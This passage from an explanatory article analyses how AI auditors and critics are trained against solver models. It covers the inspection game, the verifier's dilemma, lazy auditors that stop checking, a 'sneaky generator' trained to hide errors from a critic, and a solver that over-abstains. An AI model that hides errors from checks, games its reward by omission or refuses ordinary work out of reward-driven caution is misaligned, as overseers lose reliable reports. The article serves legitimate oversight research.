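
Agarwal and colleagues analyse this feedback as an inspection game, a model that economists and political scientists have applied to arms control, tax and crime. One player decides whether to break a rule, and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection. In their version, the solver gives a right or a wrong answer. The auditor, without reading the answer, either accepts it or audits it by sending it to a judge that never makes mistakes.

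The auditor gains *C* for catching a wrong answer and loses *F* for auditing a right one. It also loses *K* for every audit. The solver gains *T*, the temptation, from any wrong answer, and loses *G* if an audit exposes it. Agarwal and colleagues include *T* because training on human feedback can favour a plausible wrong answer over an admission of uncertainty.

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong and *u* the probability that the auditor audits it. Each player's margin is the extra reward it can expect from one choice over the other:

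solver's margin for a right answer = *uG* − *T*

auditor's margin for an audit = *pC* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *K*

With a reward of 1 for catching an error, a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and a penalty of 0.1 for each audit, the auditor's expected gain from auditing an answer is 2*p* − 1.1, where *p* is the fraction of answers that are wrong. This is positive only when more than 55% of answers are wrong. A solver that gets half its answers wrong is still unreliable, but the auditor already gets more reward by never auditing it.

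If *T* is 0.4 and *G* is 2, the solver's margin is 2*u* − 0.4, which is positive when the auditor audits more than 20% of answers. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If every answer is wrong and the auditor audits none, it gains by auditing. If it audits everything, the solver gains by answering correctly. Audits then lower the auditor's reward and catch nothing, so the auditor gains by stopping, after which the solver gains by answering incorrectly again. The principal wants correct answers and no audits, but that combination is stable only if the temptation is zero.

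The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random and neither can gain by changing its probabilities. It occurs where both margins are zero:

share of wrong answers = (*F* + *K*) / (*C* + *F*)

share of answers audited = *T* / *G*

The error rate depends only on the auditor's payoffs, and the audit rate depends only on the solver's. The table shows the effect of changing one payoff at a time.

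| Change | Wrong answers | Answers audited |
|---|---|---|
| None (*C* = 1, *F* = 1, *K* = 0.1, *G* = 2, *T* = 0.4) | 55% | 20% |
| Solver's loss *G* doubled to 4 | 55% | 10% |
| Temptation *T* doubled to 0.8 | 55% | 40% |
| Catch reward *C* raised to 4 | 22% | 20% |
| False-alarm cost *F* cut to 0.25 | 28% | 20% |
| Audit cost *K* removed | 50% | 20% |

At equilibrium, doubling the solver's loss when it is caught halves the audit rate but doesn't change the error rate. The political scientist George Tsebelis described this "paradox of penalties" around 1990. To reduce errors, the trainer has to change the auditor's payoffs. Getting the error rate down to 5% would take a catch reward of 21, and if the judge is fallible, a reward that large can reward the auditor for flagging everything.

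### Why training may not settle at the equilibrium

Agarwal and colleagues point out that learners who adjust gradually do not generally converge to this equilibrium. The next table shows two such learners with the original payoffs. In each round, the solver first lowers its log-odds of a wrong answer by twice its margin. The auditor then raises its log-odds of auditing by twice its own margin.

| Round | Wrong answers | Answers audited |
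|---|---|---|
| Start | 85% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 58% |
| 4 | 20% | 12% |
| 6 | 40% | 2% |
| 8 | 73% | 5% |
| 10 | 86% | 37% |

Errors fall to 20% after four rounds, but the improvement is temporary. Few audits seem necessary at that point, and the auditor has almost stopped auditing, so errors climb back to their starting level. Auditing then recovers, and the cycle starts again.

Agarwal and colleagues also alternate between the two models, training the solver for 75 steps with the auditor frozen, then the auditor for 75 steps on new programs from the updated solver. The auditor therefore practises on the solver's current errors rather than ones it no longer makes. However, a problem on which the solver always abstains gives the auditor nothing to practise on. In one run with fixed payoffs, auditing collapsed as correct programs became common. To deal with such difficulties, Agarwal and colleagues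 keep changing the payoffs during training.

### Tests with human players

Laboratory experiments support only part of the paradox. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) divided 196 people into two groups. Members of one group could steal money from each other, and members of the other could pay to inspect them. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) gives the payoffs for what appears to be the same experiment. A thief gained 5 points per theft and was fined either 6 or 25 if caught. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft.

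With these payoffs, the equilibrium inspection rate is 5/6 (83%) under the low fine and 5/25 (20%) under the high one. The equilibrium theft rate is 50% under both. The higher fine reduced inspection less than predicted. But it also reduced theft, and it had a stronger effect on theft than on inspection.

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports a similar experiment with 200 people in which the inspectors' incentives were changed. Stronger incentives to inspect led to less theft, as the model predicts. They also led to more inspections, although the model predicts no change in inspections.

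*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for breaking a rule with bonuses for following it. Standard theory predicts that fines improve compliance in their game and that bonuses reduce it. This prediction follows from the inspection game if the inspector collects the fines and pays the bonuses, because fines then make inspection more profitable and bonuses make it less profitable. In the experiment, fines improved compliance. *Bankers, beware*, a briefing by the same researchers, reports that bonuses did not make people work harder.

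In Rauhut's experiments, people responded to their own payoffs more than equilibrium theory predicts. A model in training should do the same at first. If the game is at its equilibrium and the trainer doubles the penalty *G* from 2 to 4, the solver's margin immediately rises from 0 to 0.4, so errors start to fall. Auditing declines only once errors are too rare for it to be worthwhile. A trainer who measures the result soon after raising the penalty may therefore see an improvement that does not last. Agarwal and colleagues take the laboratory results as a reason to evaluate the trained models themselves rather than rely on the equilibrium formula.

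### An auditor that reads before it flags

The auditor in the inspection game doesn't read answers, so it audits right and wrong ones at the same rate. A real auditor reads the answer first, so flagging stays worthwhile at much lower error rates. In the example of 1,000 solutions, 40% of wrong solutions look bad, compared with 2.5% of right ones. With the payoffs above, an auditor that doesn't read stops when the error rate falls below 55%. One that reads gains by flagging bad-looking solutions until the error rate falls below about 7%. Auditing can still collapse if errors become rarer than that.

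The solver's margin also changes, because wrong answers now face more scrutiny than right ones. Agarwal and colleagues derive the new margin for their random review protocol, in which the judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share ρ of the others. Let *w* be the probability that the judge reviews a wrong answer, and *r* the probability that it reviews a right one. Among reviewed answers, the judge rejects a share *a* of the right ones and accepts a share *b* of the wrong ones. Finally, let ε be the chance that the solver's answer turns out the opposite of what it aimed for, as when it tries to answer correctly and makes a mistake. Then:

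solver's margin = (1 − 2ε) × *G* × [*w*(1 − *b*) − *ra*] − *T*

The solver loses *G* with probability *w*(1 − *b*) if its answer is wrong and *ra* if it is right. Only the difference between these probabilities discourages errors. A solver that often fails to do what it aims for has less control over which probability applies, so the penalty influences it less.

If the auditor flags the 100 bad-looking solutions and ρ is 10%, the judge reviews 46% of wrong solutions and about 12% of right ones, or 190 of the 1,000. We also assume that the judge rejects 20% of right solutions and accepts 5% of wrong ones, and we keep *G* at 2 and *T* at 0.4.

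| How the judge's reviews are chosen | Wrong solutions reviewed | Right solutions reviewed | Solver's margin if ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By flags, plus 10% random review | 46% | 12% | +0.43 |
| At random, with the same total of 190 | 19% | 19% | −0.12 |
| By 10% random review alone | 10% | 10% | −0.25 |

For the same number of reviews, an auditor that reads solutions discourages wrong answers, unlike one that picks at random. If ε is 10%, the margin in the first row falls to 0.26, which is still positive.

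Random review also limits the paradox of penalties. In the original game, only the auditor's incentives limit how far the audit rate can fall. Under random review, the judge always sees at least a share ρ of wrong answers, so even if the auditor flags nothing, the solver's margin in the last row becomes positive once *G* is above 5.3. However, a penalty that large makes training noisy because it is applied rarely, and it sometimes falls on a right answer that the judge has wrongly rejected.

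The margin is not always positive. Agarwal and colleagues note that an auditor that flags right answers more often than wrong ones can reverse the incentive, even if the judge is better than chance. With the judge above, this happens if right answers are more than 4.75 times as likely as wrong ones to reach the judge. The judge may also be less accurate on the answers it reviews than on answers in general, and all these rates can change as the two models adapt to each other.

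The inspection game also leaves out much of what a solver does. A penalty can make a solver abstain from a problem beyond its ability, but it can't make the solver get it right. When tests expose every wrong program during training, the solver has a reason to write correct code whether or not the auditor flags anything. Under Agarwal and colleagues' default payoffs, for example, a correct program earns the solver 1, an uncaught faulty one 0.1 and a caught one −1. The game fits better when the judge can check only some of the answers.

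### The verifier's dilemma

If every answer is right, an auditor that approves them all unread gives the same verdicts as one that checks each line, with less work. Researchers on blockchains, where a network of computers must verify its members' work, call this the verifier's dilemma. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove a general version in *It Takes Two*. They assume that a verifier reports only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking takes some effort. Under these conditions, no payment scheme has a stable outcome in which the provers always work honestly and the verifiers always check.

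If all the work is honest, a verifier that reports "success" without checking receives the same reward as one that checks, and saves the effort. A larger reward for catching cheats makes no difference, because there are none to catch. Zhao and colleagues explain that penalties can lower the rate of cheating but can't eliminate it.

The dilemma begins before errors disappear. Suppose reading a solution reduces the auditor's reward by 0.02, with the other payoffs as before. At an error rate of 20%, flagging the bad-looking solutions in a batch of 1,000 earns 80 for catches, minus 20 for false alarms and 10 for the audits. The net gain is 50, or 0.05 per solution, which is more than the 0.02 lost by reading. At an error rate of 10%, the gain is only about 0.011 per solution, so the auditor earns more by passing everything unread. The break-even error rate is about 12%.

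When every answer is right, careful reading earns the auditor no more reward than passing everything, and each false alarm lowers its reward. Training therefore favours passing everything, even when the trainer adds no penalty for careful reading, such as a penalty on long outputs.

Planting errors can restore the auditor's incentive to read solutions. Several blockchain protocols insert deliberate errors and reward verifiers for finding them. According to Zhao and colleagues, this works on lazy verifiers as long as the expected reward covers the cost of checking. In the example, if the solver's own error rate has fallen to 2% and the trainer replaces 11% of its solutions with faulty copies, the overall error rate rises to about 13%, and the auditor again has reason to read the solutions. This assumes that planted errors look bad as often as natural ones do. The trainer should also leave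 the planted errors out of the solver's reward, because the solver did not make them.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a related result from 2012, in which the economist David Rahman showed that a principal can keep a monitor honest, even when monitoring takes effort, by occasionally arranging violations to test it. The hidden random review that Agarwal and colleagues use has a similar purpose but exposes only errors that already exist. If the solver makes almost none, random review finds almost nothing, and an auditor that has stopped reading the solutions still appears to be doing well.

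### Opposing rewards

The paradox of penalties depends on the trainer setting the solver's loss and the auditor's catch reward separately. If the trainer instead makes the two equal and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, a harsher penalty reduces errors, because it also makes catching them more valuable to the auditor. With both at 2, the equilibrium error rate is 37% and the audit rate is 20%. Raising both to 4 lowers the rates to 22% and 10%.

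Much of the work on training language models as opponents goes back to prover-verifier games, in which one model learns to produce answers and another learns to check them. Anil and colleagues introduced the approach in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). Agarwal and colleagues cite this line of work as showing that the equilibrium depends on how the game is designed. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) later paired a powerful prover with a weak verifier to make the prover's solutions easier to follow. Chen, Zhang and colleagues observe in *SPC* (2025) that this pairing also lowered the prover's performance.

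### The Self-Play Critic

Chen and colleagues changed the opponent's task. Their auditor, the Self-Play Critic (SPC), plays against a model that writes errors instead of solutions. They call this model the sneaky generator. Because it improves at hiding errors and not at avoiding them, the critic doesn't run out of errors to find. Each game has five steps:

1. A separate solver writes a correct solution to a mathematics problem, and the system picks one step at random. Chen and colleagues used several solvers with 7 to 32 billion parameters.
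2. The sneaky generator chooses one of five types of error and rewrites the step to contain it.
3. The solver finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as a valid error only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered version never does.
4. The critic reads the problem, the earlier steps and the altered step. It writes a short analysis and decides whether the step is correct.
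5. The winner receives +1 and the loser −1.

| Altered step | Critic's verdict | Sneaky generator | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a valid error | Not asked | −1 | – |
| Valid error | Wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Valid error | Right | +1 | −1 |

Without the validation rule, the sneaky generator could win by leaving the step correct, because the critic would rightly approve it and lose. The rule makes this strategy very unlikely to work. If a harmless rewrite still leads to the right answer 75% of the time, the chance that eight continuations all fail is about 0.0015%.

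The rule is worse at keeping real errors. Like other labels based on sampled continuations, it misses many errors that the solver sometimes corrects, so the system discards them. The critic is therefore trained more on errors that ruin the solution than on ones that a solver tends to notice and correct. A principal who cares about the reasoning itself would want the critic to catch both.

A critic that saw only altered steps could win by calling every step wrong. Chen and colleagues prevent this by mixing in correct steps from correct solutions. They also train the critic on equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts, and the sneaky generator on equal numbers of undetected errors, detected errors and failed attempts to write an error.

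Both players started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and both depended on human labels at first. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the sneaky generator on pairs of right and wrong steps from PRM800K, and the critic on about 21,800 model-written critiques whose verdicts matched PRM800K's labels. The later rounds of reinforcement learning needed no new human labels.

During training, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench and from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size scored 71.4% on PRM800K. Solvers also did better on two sets of mathematics problems when the critic checked each step as they worked, which let them discard a wrong step and try again.

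The sneaky generator and the critic have to be evenly matched. The first generator was weaker than the first critic, and the gap widened after one round of training for both. Chen and colleagues therefore paired the improved generator with the original critic to produce the data for the second round. The critic trained on these more balanced games improved further.

Balanced games give the critic more of its own mistakes to learn from. Out of 1,000 valid errors, a critic that detects 95% misses only 50, while one that detects 60% misses 400. The sneaky generator likewise learns little about deception if it almost never succeeds.

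### An external validator for each accusation

In the debate experiments described earlier, the critic could win by persuading the judge to reject a right answer. *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking each of the critic's claims with an external validator. The solver writes a text or a program, and the critic names one likely error in it, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input that the program mishandles. The validator checks only that point. If it confirms the error, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the solver gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

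A bluff earns the critic nothing, provided the validator is reliable. The game also saves a great deal of checking. An output is fully correct only if it passes every possible check, which is the same as passing the check it is most likely to fail. A perfect critic would always find that check, so Wu and colleagues can write the solver's objective as

maximise over solvers, minimise over critics: average result of the critic's chosen check

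where the result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

A critic that misses errors gives the solver a weaker signal. Suppose a biography contains 27 facts, one of them false. A critic that picks a fact at random finds the false one about 4% of the time, so the flawed biography earns an average reward of 0.96, compared with 1 for a flawless one. If the critic finds the false fact 60% of the time, the flawed biography earns only 0.40 on average. A critic that stopped learning would become useless as the solver eliminated the errors the critic could find, because the remaining errors would barely reduce the solver's reward.

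Wu and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference. They trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. The table gives the results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B. The factual score is the share of stated facts that are correct.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Factual score | Validator checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
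| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Learned reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC produced the fewest errors and used less than a fifth of the checks that the exhaustive method needed. It also produced slightly fewer correct facts than that method. The reward creates this risk because a solver can avoid accusations by leaving out anything doubtful.

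Wu and colleagues also applied the method to code, where no list of checks can be complete and the critic proposes a test case. The trained solver had a higher average score than two competing methods with 9% of the training data they used. It averaged 53.2 when trained from one version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 56.6 from another.

All these figures measure the solver. The critic has to make an accusation every time, and on a flawless output it earns 0 whatever it writes. It therefore learns where an error is most likely to be, but not when to accept a solution. To use it as an auditor, the principal would have to run the validator on every accusation or train the critic separately to judge whether an accusation is worth making.

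### Training both players towards the truth

The two models can cooperate instead of competing. *RL Tango* (2025), by Zha and colleagues, is one of several methods that train a solver together with a learned verifier. In a cooperative version of this training, the trainer could reward the verifier for agreeing with the judge, and the solver for right answers that the verifier also accepts. The verifier would then gain nothing by rejecting a right answer, so its verdicts could be useful after training.

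Cooperation brings back the problem of a shrinking supply of errors. As the solver improves, the verifier earns more and more of its reward by accepting everything, and no opponent produces harder errors for it to find. The trainer would have to supply errors by other means, such as keeping wrong solutions from earlier solvers or planting new errors.

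## Changing the reward during training

A trainer who fixes the payoffs in advance has to guess how the solver and the auditor will behave by the end of training. The solver may make fewer errors or start to abstain, and the auditor may stop flagging. With an adaptive reward, the trainer can revise the payoffs when this happens, but needs a rule for choosing the new ones.

Agarwal and colleagues use a loop that runs at two speeds:

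1. A controller chooses one payoff table from a fixed list. The table sets the rewards for both the solver and the auditor.
2. The trainer holds that table fixed while the solver trains, and then while the auditor trains.
3. Both models work on fresh tasks. The judge classifies the outcomes, and the trainer averages the principal's values over them.
4. The controller records this average as the result for the table and chooses the next one. The models keep what they have learned.

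The payoffs change from round to round, but the principal's values do not. The experiment used the values from the first section, which range from 1.0 for a correct pass to −1.0 for a miss. A program cut off at the length limit counted as 0.

The controller has to give the models time to adapt to one reward table before switching to another. Otherwise, the next measurement mostly reflects the previous table, and the controller attributes the result to the wrong one. Even with long rounds, results are hard to compare, because a table tried in round 60 starts with better-trained models than one tried in round 6.

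### The experiment at Princeton

Agarwal, Lin, Braverman and Hazan tested this loop on programming problems. The solver writes a program or abstains, and the auditor writes one assertion or abstains. Both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct.

The training set had 3,609 problems, about 91% of them from a collection called APPS. Training ran for 80 rounds of 150 GRPO steps, split evenly between the solver and the auditor. The comparison of results used 200 other problems with eight samples each, and was separate from the evaluation that guided the controller.

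They trained four systems:

- **Adaptive:** the controller chose among eight payoff tables.
- **Fixed default:** both models trained on the default table throughout.
- **Fixed binary:** both models trained on rewards of 1 and 0 throughout.
- **Solver only:** the solver trained alone for 150 steps per round, with 1 for a correct program and 0 for anything else.

All four had the same number of training steps, but the three with an auditor used more computation because they also generated and ran its assertions.

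### The eight payoff tables

A correct program earns the solver 1 under every table. The solver's other payoffs vary as follows. The last row is a plain average, added here for comparison.

| Payoff table | Solver abstains | Wrong and caught | Wrong and not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.10 |
| Medium abstention | 0.20 | −1.00 | 0.10 |
| High abstention | 0.55 | −1.00 | 0.10 |
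| Strict on caught errors | 0.10 | −1.80 | −0.20 |
| Lenient on caught errors | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.35 |
| Audit-seeking | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.10 |
| Averse to false alarms | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.10 |
| Penalty for silent failures | 0.10 | −1.00 | −0.55 |
| Average of the eight | 0.17 | −1.03 | 0.01 |

The first five tables give the auditor the same payoffs, and the other three change them. The threshold in the last column comes from the formula for graded rewards.

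| Payoff table | Catch | False alarm | Abstains on a right program | Abstains on a wrong program | Assertion misses the error | Invalid output | Flagging threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default and four others | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.15 | −2.0 | 51% |
| Audit-seeking | 1.70 | −0.55 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.65 | −1.2 | 22% |
| Averse to false alarms | 0.75 | −1.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 71% |
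| Penalty for silent failures | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.35 | −1.25 | −1.0 | 43% |

In the example of 1,000 solutions, flagging both the doubtful and the bad-looking groups would be worthwhile under the audit-seeking payoffs. Under the other three sets of payoffs, only the bad-looking group is worth flagging.

These thresholds assume, for simplicity, that every assertion against a wrong program exposes the error, that every assertion against a correct one raises a false alarm, that the auditor never produces invalid output, and that training maximises the average reward. Agarwal and colleagues normalised rewards within each group. If they divided by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, this partly removed the differences between the tables.

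Invalid output can raise the threshold considerably, because the auditor risks producing it when it makes an attempt but not when it abstains. Suppose that 40% of the auditor's valid assertions against wrong programs expose the error, and 30% of those against correct programs raise a false alarm. The default threshold is then 53%, close to the simple estimate. If 10% of the auditor's attempts are also invalid, and each of these loses 2 points, the threshold rises to 87%.

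### How the controller chooses a table

Choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs is called a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". The controller has to use tables that have done well, but it also has to keep trying the others in case they are better. Agarwal and colleagues used discounted Thompson sampling, which works as follows:

1. Try every table once.
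2. Keep two running numbers for each table, a total of its results and a count of its uses. After each round, multiply all of these numbers by 0.9, then add the new result and a count of 1 to the table just used.
3. Estimate each table's value by dividing its total by its count.
4. Draw a random score for each table from a bell curve centred on its estimate. The curve is wider for tables with a low count.
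5. Use the table with the highest score in the next round.

The standard deviation of the bell curve is

σ / √(discounted count + 1)

where σ sets the amount of exploration. The paper gives it as 0.55 in its list of settings and 0.65 in its description of the algorithm.

Suppose a table scored 0.05 ten rounds ago and 0.20 in the latest round. The old result now has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so the estimate is (0.20 + 0.35 × 0.05) / 1.35 = 0.16, closer to the recent result than the plain average of 0.125. Discounting is useful because a table's effect can change as the models learn, but it prevents the controller from accumulating much evidence. With a factor of 0.9, the counts of all eight tables can't add up to more than 10, however long training lasts.

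If the controller uses the tables about equally often, each table has a discounted count of around 1.25, and its random scores have a standard deviation of about 0.37 (with σ at 0.55). If one table is better than another by 0.1 and the controller estimates this difference accurately, the better table would still get the higher score only 58% of the time. With these settings, the controller can't reliably favour the better table unless the difference is large.

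### Results of the four runs

The researchers measured how often the solver submitted a wrong program, as a share of all samples. They call this the hallucination rate.

| Training | Wrong programs at the end | Principal's value on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 28.6% | Rises from negative to clearly positive |
| Fixed default | 59.8% | Negative throughout |
| Fixed binary | 60.8% | Rises to about zero |
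| Solver only | 62.2% | Not compared |

The adaptive run started at 61.9%, so it more than halved the share of wrong programs. The other three runs ended close to 61.9%.

Under the fixed default table, the auditor abstained on 99.7% of programs at a check after round 46. The principal's value was −0.166, worse than the −0.053 that the untrained pair had scored on the same problems.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this collapse by the inspection game, in which auditing stops being worthwhile once errors become rare. But on the held-out problems, about 60% of all samples were still wrong programs at the end of training. At that rate, with the simple threshold of 51%, even an auditor that could not tell right programs from wrong ones would get more reward by flagging everything than by abstaining. The solver may have done better on the training problems, which would make their explanation more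 plausible.

The penalty of 2 for invalid output and GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards may each be part of the cause. Suppose a program is right, seven of the auditor's eight outputs abstain, and the eighth makes a true assertion that the program passes. Each abstention earns 0.05 and the assertion earns 0. Despite this small difference, the division gives the harmless assertion an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had raised a false alarm. An assertion that fails to expose a bug also gets −2.65 if the other seven outputs abstain. Only groups in which an assertion exposes a bug would then push the auditor towards writing assertions.

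### Why the solver made fewer wrong attempts

Most of the improvement came from abstention. To test whether the solver abstained on the right problems, Agarwal and colleagues blocked the abstention output in the final adaptive solver, forcing it to attempt every problem. Its programs were wrong 86% of the time on problems where it would have abstained, compared with 58% on all problems. The solver had therefore learned to recognise many of the problems it would fail.

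The 58% also shows that the solver had improved little at programming, since the untrained solver wrote wrong programs in 61.9% of samples. If forcing the solver to answer did not change the programs it would have written anyway, these figures imply that it normally abstained on about a third of samples.

None of the other runs gave the solver a good reason to abstain. Under the solver-only and binary rewards, an abstention and a wrong program both earn 0, so the solver loses nothing by trying. Under the default table, an abstention and a wrong program that the auditor misses both earn 0.1, so once the auditor has stopped flagging errors, attempting a problem is always at least as good as abstaining. If the auditor caught 30% of wrong programs, the solver would do better to abstain whenever its chance of success was below 27%.

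In the adaptive run, by contrast, four of the eight tables reward abstaining more than an uncaught error. On average across all eight, abstaining earns 0.17 and an uncaught error earns 0.01. A solver given these average rewards should abstain when its chance of success is below 16%, even if the auditor catches no errors.

Rewarding the solver for abstaining can make it abstain too often. A further run without an auditor raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.1 and left the rest unchanged. The solver abstained on 97.5% of the held-out samples and solved 1.5%. To maximize its average reward, it should have abstained only when its chance of success was below 10%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards could again explain the excess. If seven attempts at a problem fail and one output abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct program would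 get in its place.

### Whether adaptation caused the gain

The adaptive run differed from the fixed runs in several ways, only the last of which requires a controller: it used payoffs that the fixed runs never had, it switched between tables, and it chose each table based on earlier results.

The controller seems to have barely favored any table over the others. It used each one between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds and ended with nearly equal estimates of their values. Random picks would give each table 10 uses on average, with a typical deviation of about 3, so the actual counts were more even than expected by chance. Thompson sampling evens out the counts when its estimates are close, because it tends to return to tables it has not used for a while.

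The variation itself may therefore explain the gain. Some tables push the solver towards abstaining, and the lenient one pushes it towards attempting. Alternating between them could stop the solver from settling into either extreme, and the tables that penalize silence could make an auditor respond again after the default table had nearly silenced it. A run that switched among the eight tables at random would test this, but Agarwal and colleagues don't report one. A run that held the average payoffs fixed would show whether switching matters.

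The researchers also varied the number of rounds while keeping the total amount of training about the same. Forty rounds with twice as many steps each gave a better final result than 80 rounds, and 160 shorter rounds gave a worse one. This supports the advice to let the models adapt before changing the table. It does not suggest that the controller's choices mattered, since the controller had half as many results to learn from with 40 rounds.

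The two fixed tables were also weak comparisons. A commenter on *alignment as equilibrium design*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, asked why anyone should expect the default table to do well by itself. The co-author replied that all the baselines had matching compute and that one of them used the table the controller chose most often. But every table was used 8 to 11 times, so being chosen most often is weak evidence of quality, and a table that works well in rotation may still fail alone.

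The binary reward table gave the auditor 1 for catching a wrong program and 1 for an assertion that a right program passed, but nothing for abstaining on a right program. The auditor's best strategy was so always to write an assertion, which kept it active. An ordinary binary reward would also reward abstaining on a right program, because it rewards any correct verdict. The experiment therefore does not show that adaptive rewards beat an ordinary binary reward for the auditor.

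The same commenter proposed another useful test, which is to freeze the rewards once the adaptive run has reached a good result and then keep training the models. If performance then declined, changing the rewards would have had an effect that no single table could have.

Each figure comes from a single training run. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for differences between runs with identical settings, which can end differently, especially when one model's collapse affects the other. The researchers ran additional seeds during development but did not report all of them. The gap between 28.6% and about 60% is probably too large to be entirely luck, but smaller differences in the experiment are less certain.

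### How much the auditor learned

Agarwal and colleagues saved eight versions of each model from the adaptive run and tested all 64 pairs to separate the two models' contributions. The table shows the principal's value for some of these pairs.

| Solver | Untrained auditor | Auditor after round 22 | Final auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.053 | 0.078 | 0.085 |
| After round 22 | 0.010 | 0.202 | 0.120 |
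| Final | 0.176 | 0.286 | 0.213 |
| Average over all eight solvers | 0.043 | 0.197 | 0.173 |

Training both models raised the value by 0.266, from −0.053 to 0.213. Training only the solver would have raised it by 0.229. With the final solver, replacing the untrained auditor with the final one added 0.037, which is about the size of the sampling error for a single pair. The auditor was more useful to the untrained solver, which submitted more wrong programs.

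The auditor's average value peaked at round 22 and was slightly lower at the end. The decline may be due to chance, but the later rounds brought no further improvement. By then the solver was abstaining on many problems it would have failed, so the auditor had fewer wrong programs to practise on. A trainer who wants to deploy the auditor should save versions throughout training and compare them, since the last one may not be the best.

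In another test, the solver received the auditor's comments and revised its program. In the adaptive run, the revisions fixed 10 programs and broke 13. In the fixed binary run, they fixed 15 and broke 4. These results depend on how each solver uses feedback as well as on the auditor, and the numbers are small. They provide no evidence that the adaptive reward produced a more helpful auditor.

The method also worked with a weaker auditor. When the researchers paired the 7-billion-parameter solver with a 3-billion-parameter auditor, the principal's value reached 0.17. They take this as a hint that the approach could help with scalable oversight. Since the final solver scored 0.176 with an untrained auditor, the result may be due more to the solver than to the small auditor.

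### Transfer to harder problems

The researchers then tested the models on 400 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which were much harder for the solver than the training problems. The adaptive solver submitted wrong programs on 56.8% of the contest problems, compared with 84.0% for the fixed binary solver and 85.3% for the untrained one. The programs it did submit were also more likely to be correct. When forced to attempt the problems it would have abstained on, it failed 99% of the time.

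Even so, the principal's value was lower for the adaptive pair than for the untrained, fixed binary and solver-only systems. The adaptive solver abstained much more, and it solved fewer problems in total than the fixed binary solver.

Abstaining on hopeless problems can lower the value because the principal assigns 0.5 to a wrong program that the auditor catches and only 0.1 to an abstention. A wrong program that the auditor misses is worth −1. If the auditor catches a share *k* of wrong programs, submitting one is therefore worth 0.5*k* − (1 − *k*) on average. This is more than 0.1 when *k* is above 73%, so the principal then prefers a wrong program to an abstention.

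A real principal probably wouldn't agree, since a caught error still takes time to deal with. Agarwal and colleagues suggest adjusting the values for the new kind of problem, or continuing to adapt the rewards on it. An adaptive reward is adjusted towards whatever the principal's values favour, so errors in those values matter more than errors in any one payoff table.

### Holding a target rate

A trainer who has a specific behaviour in mind can use a simpler rule. Suppose the principal will accept false alarms on 10% of right solutions. After each round, the trainer measures the false-alarm rate and adjusts the penalty:

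new penalty = old penalty + step size × (measured rate − target rate)

The penalty goes up when the auditor raises more false alarms than the target and comes down, but never below zero, when it raises fewer. The trainer can tell from the measured false alarms whether to raise or lower the penalty, without comparing eight tables.

The next table applies this rule to the example of 1,000 solutions, with a penalty of 1 for a miss, a step size of 2 and an auditor that adapts fully in each round.

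| Round | False-alarm penalty | Flagging threshold | Solutions flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 20% | 400 | 28.8% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 38% | 100 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 32% | 100 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 25% | 400 | 28.8% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 41% | 100 | 2.5% |

The rate averages about 10% in the long run but never settles there, because the auditor flags either all 300 doubtful solutions or none of them. An auditor that could distinguish among those solutions would come closer to the target, and adjusting the penalty in smaller steps would reduce its swings. The rate also has to be measured accurately enough. With 200 correct solutions and a true rate of 10%, the measured rate is typically off by about two percentage points.

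This rule can keep an auditor flagging errors as the solver improves. For example, when the base rate of errors is 5%, an auditor with equal penalties for misses and false alarms stops flagging. Its false-alarm rate drops to zero, which is below the target, so the trainer lowers the false-alarm penalty until flagging increases the expected reward again.

The rule can also go wrong when the solver makes almost no errors, because it keeps lowering the penalty to reach a false-alarm rate that the principal never wanted for its own sake. A minimum penalty prevents this. The trainer could instead hold precision constant, which is easier to measure because the judge reviews every flagged solution. However, an auditor that flags nothing has no precision to measure, so the trainer would need another rule to get it flagging again.

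Under standard GRPO, changing the penalty may have no effect unless the trainer first applies one of the remedies described for graded rewards.

Three recent papers use parts of this procedure for other purposes. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) comes closest. It describes DAPO-V, a training method for models that handle images as well as text. The method gives more weight to questions on which people are less accurate, and it adjusts the extra weight during training according to a "risk budget". For comparison, the researchers also trained models with the weight held fixed. In these runs, a right answer earns *u* and a wrong one −*u*, where

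*u* = 1 + λ(1 − human accuracy)

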